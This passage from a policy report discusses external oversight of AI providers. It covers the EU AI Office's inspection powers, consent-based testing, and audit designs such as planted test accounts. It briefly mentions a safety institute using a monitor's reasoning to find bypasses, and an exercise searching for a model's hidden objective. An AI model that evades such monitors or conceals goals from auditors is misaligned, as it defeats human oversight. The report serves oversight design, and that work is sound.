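The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the outside bodies. Under the 2026 regulation, it can order a company to explain an AI system, give access to it and keep relevant data. The Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and its officials can enter company offices, copy records and question staff. A company that resists an inspection the Office has ordered faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

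These powers cover systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The office can enforce only what the Act requires, so it could not penalise a provider merely for failing to detect ordinary fraud on a general assistant.

The monitoring duty that Article 72 places on providers does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces that use a system, according to the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024). If Europe classed a network like Flock's as high-risk, the company would probably not have to analyse officers' searches, which is where journalists found the misuse in the United States.

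Most other outside checks depend on the provider's consent. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, it saw the wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and both helped it find bypasses. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot saw categories and percentages but no conversations. The EU's code of practice commits companies to give independent evaluators access to their models after release, but that access does not show evaluators what users are doing.

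What evaluators find may depend on how much they can see. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That exercise concerned a flaw in a model, but an auditor looking for missed misuse faces a similar problem if the provider supplies only totals. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which poorly suits safeguards that change every few weeks.

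Reading people's conversations would give an auditor the most information, but it would seriously intrude on privacy. Much of the audit does not require it. An auditor could use case numbers and dates to check the overlap between two channels, then read a small sample of confirmed cases, with names removed, to see whether staff had matched them correctly.

Outsiders can also plant their own test cases, which involve no real user's data. The provider would have to agree in advance to limit the tests to fake targets and not to treat them as an attack. Only one or two of its staff, outside the monitoring team, should know which accounts belong to the testers. Otherwise reviewers could watch those accounts more closely, and the auditor would measure how well the provider performs when it knows someone is checking.
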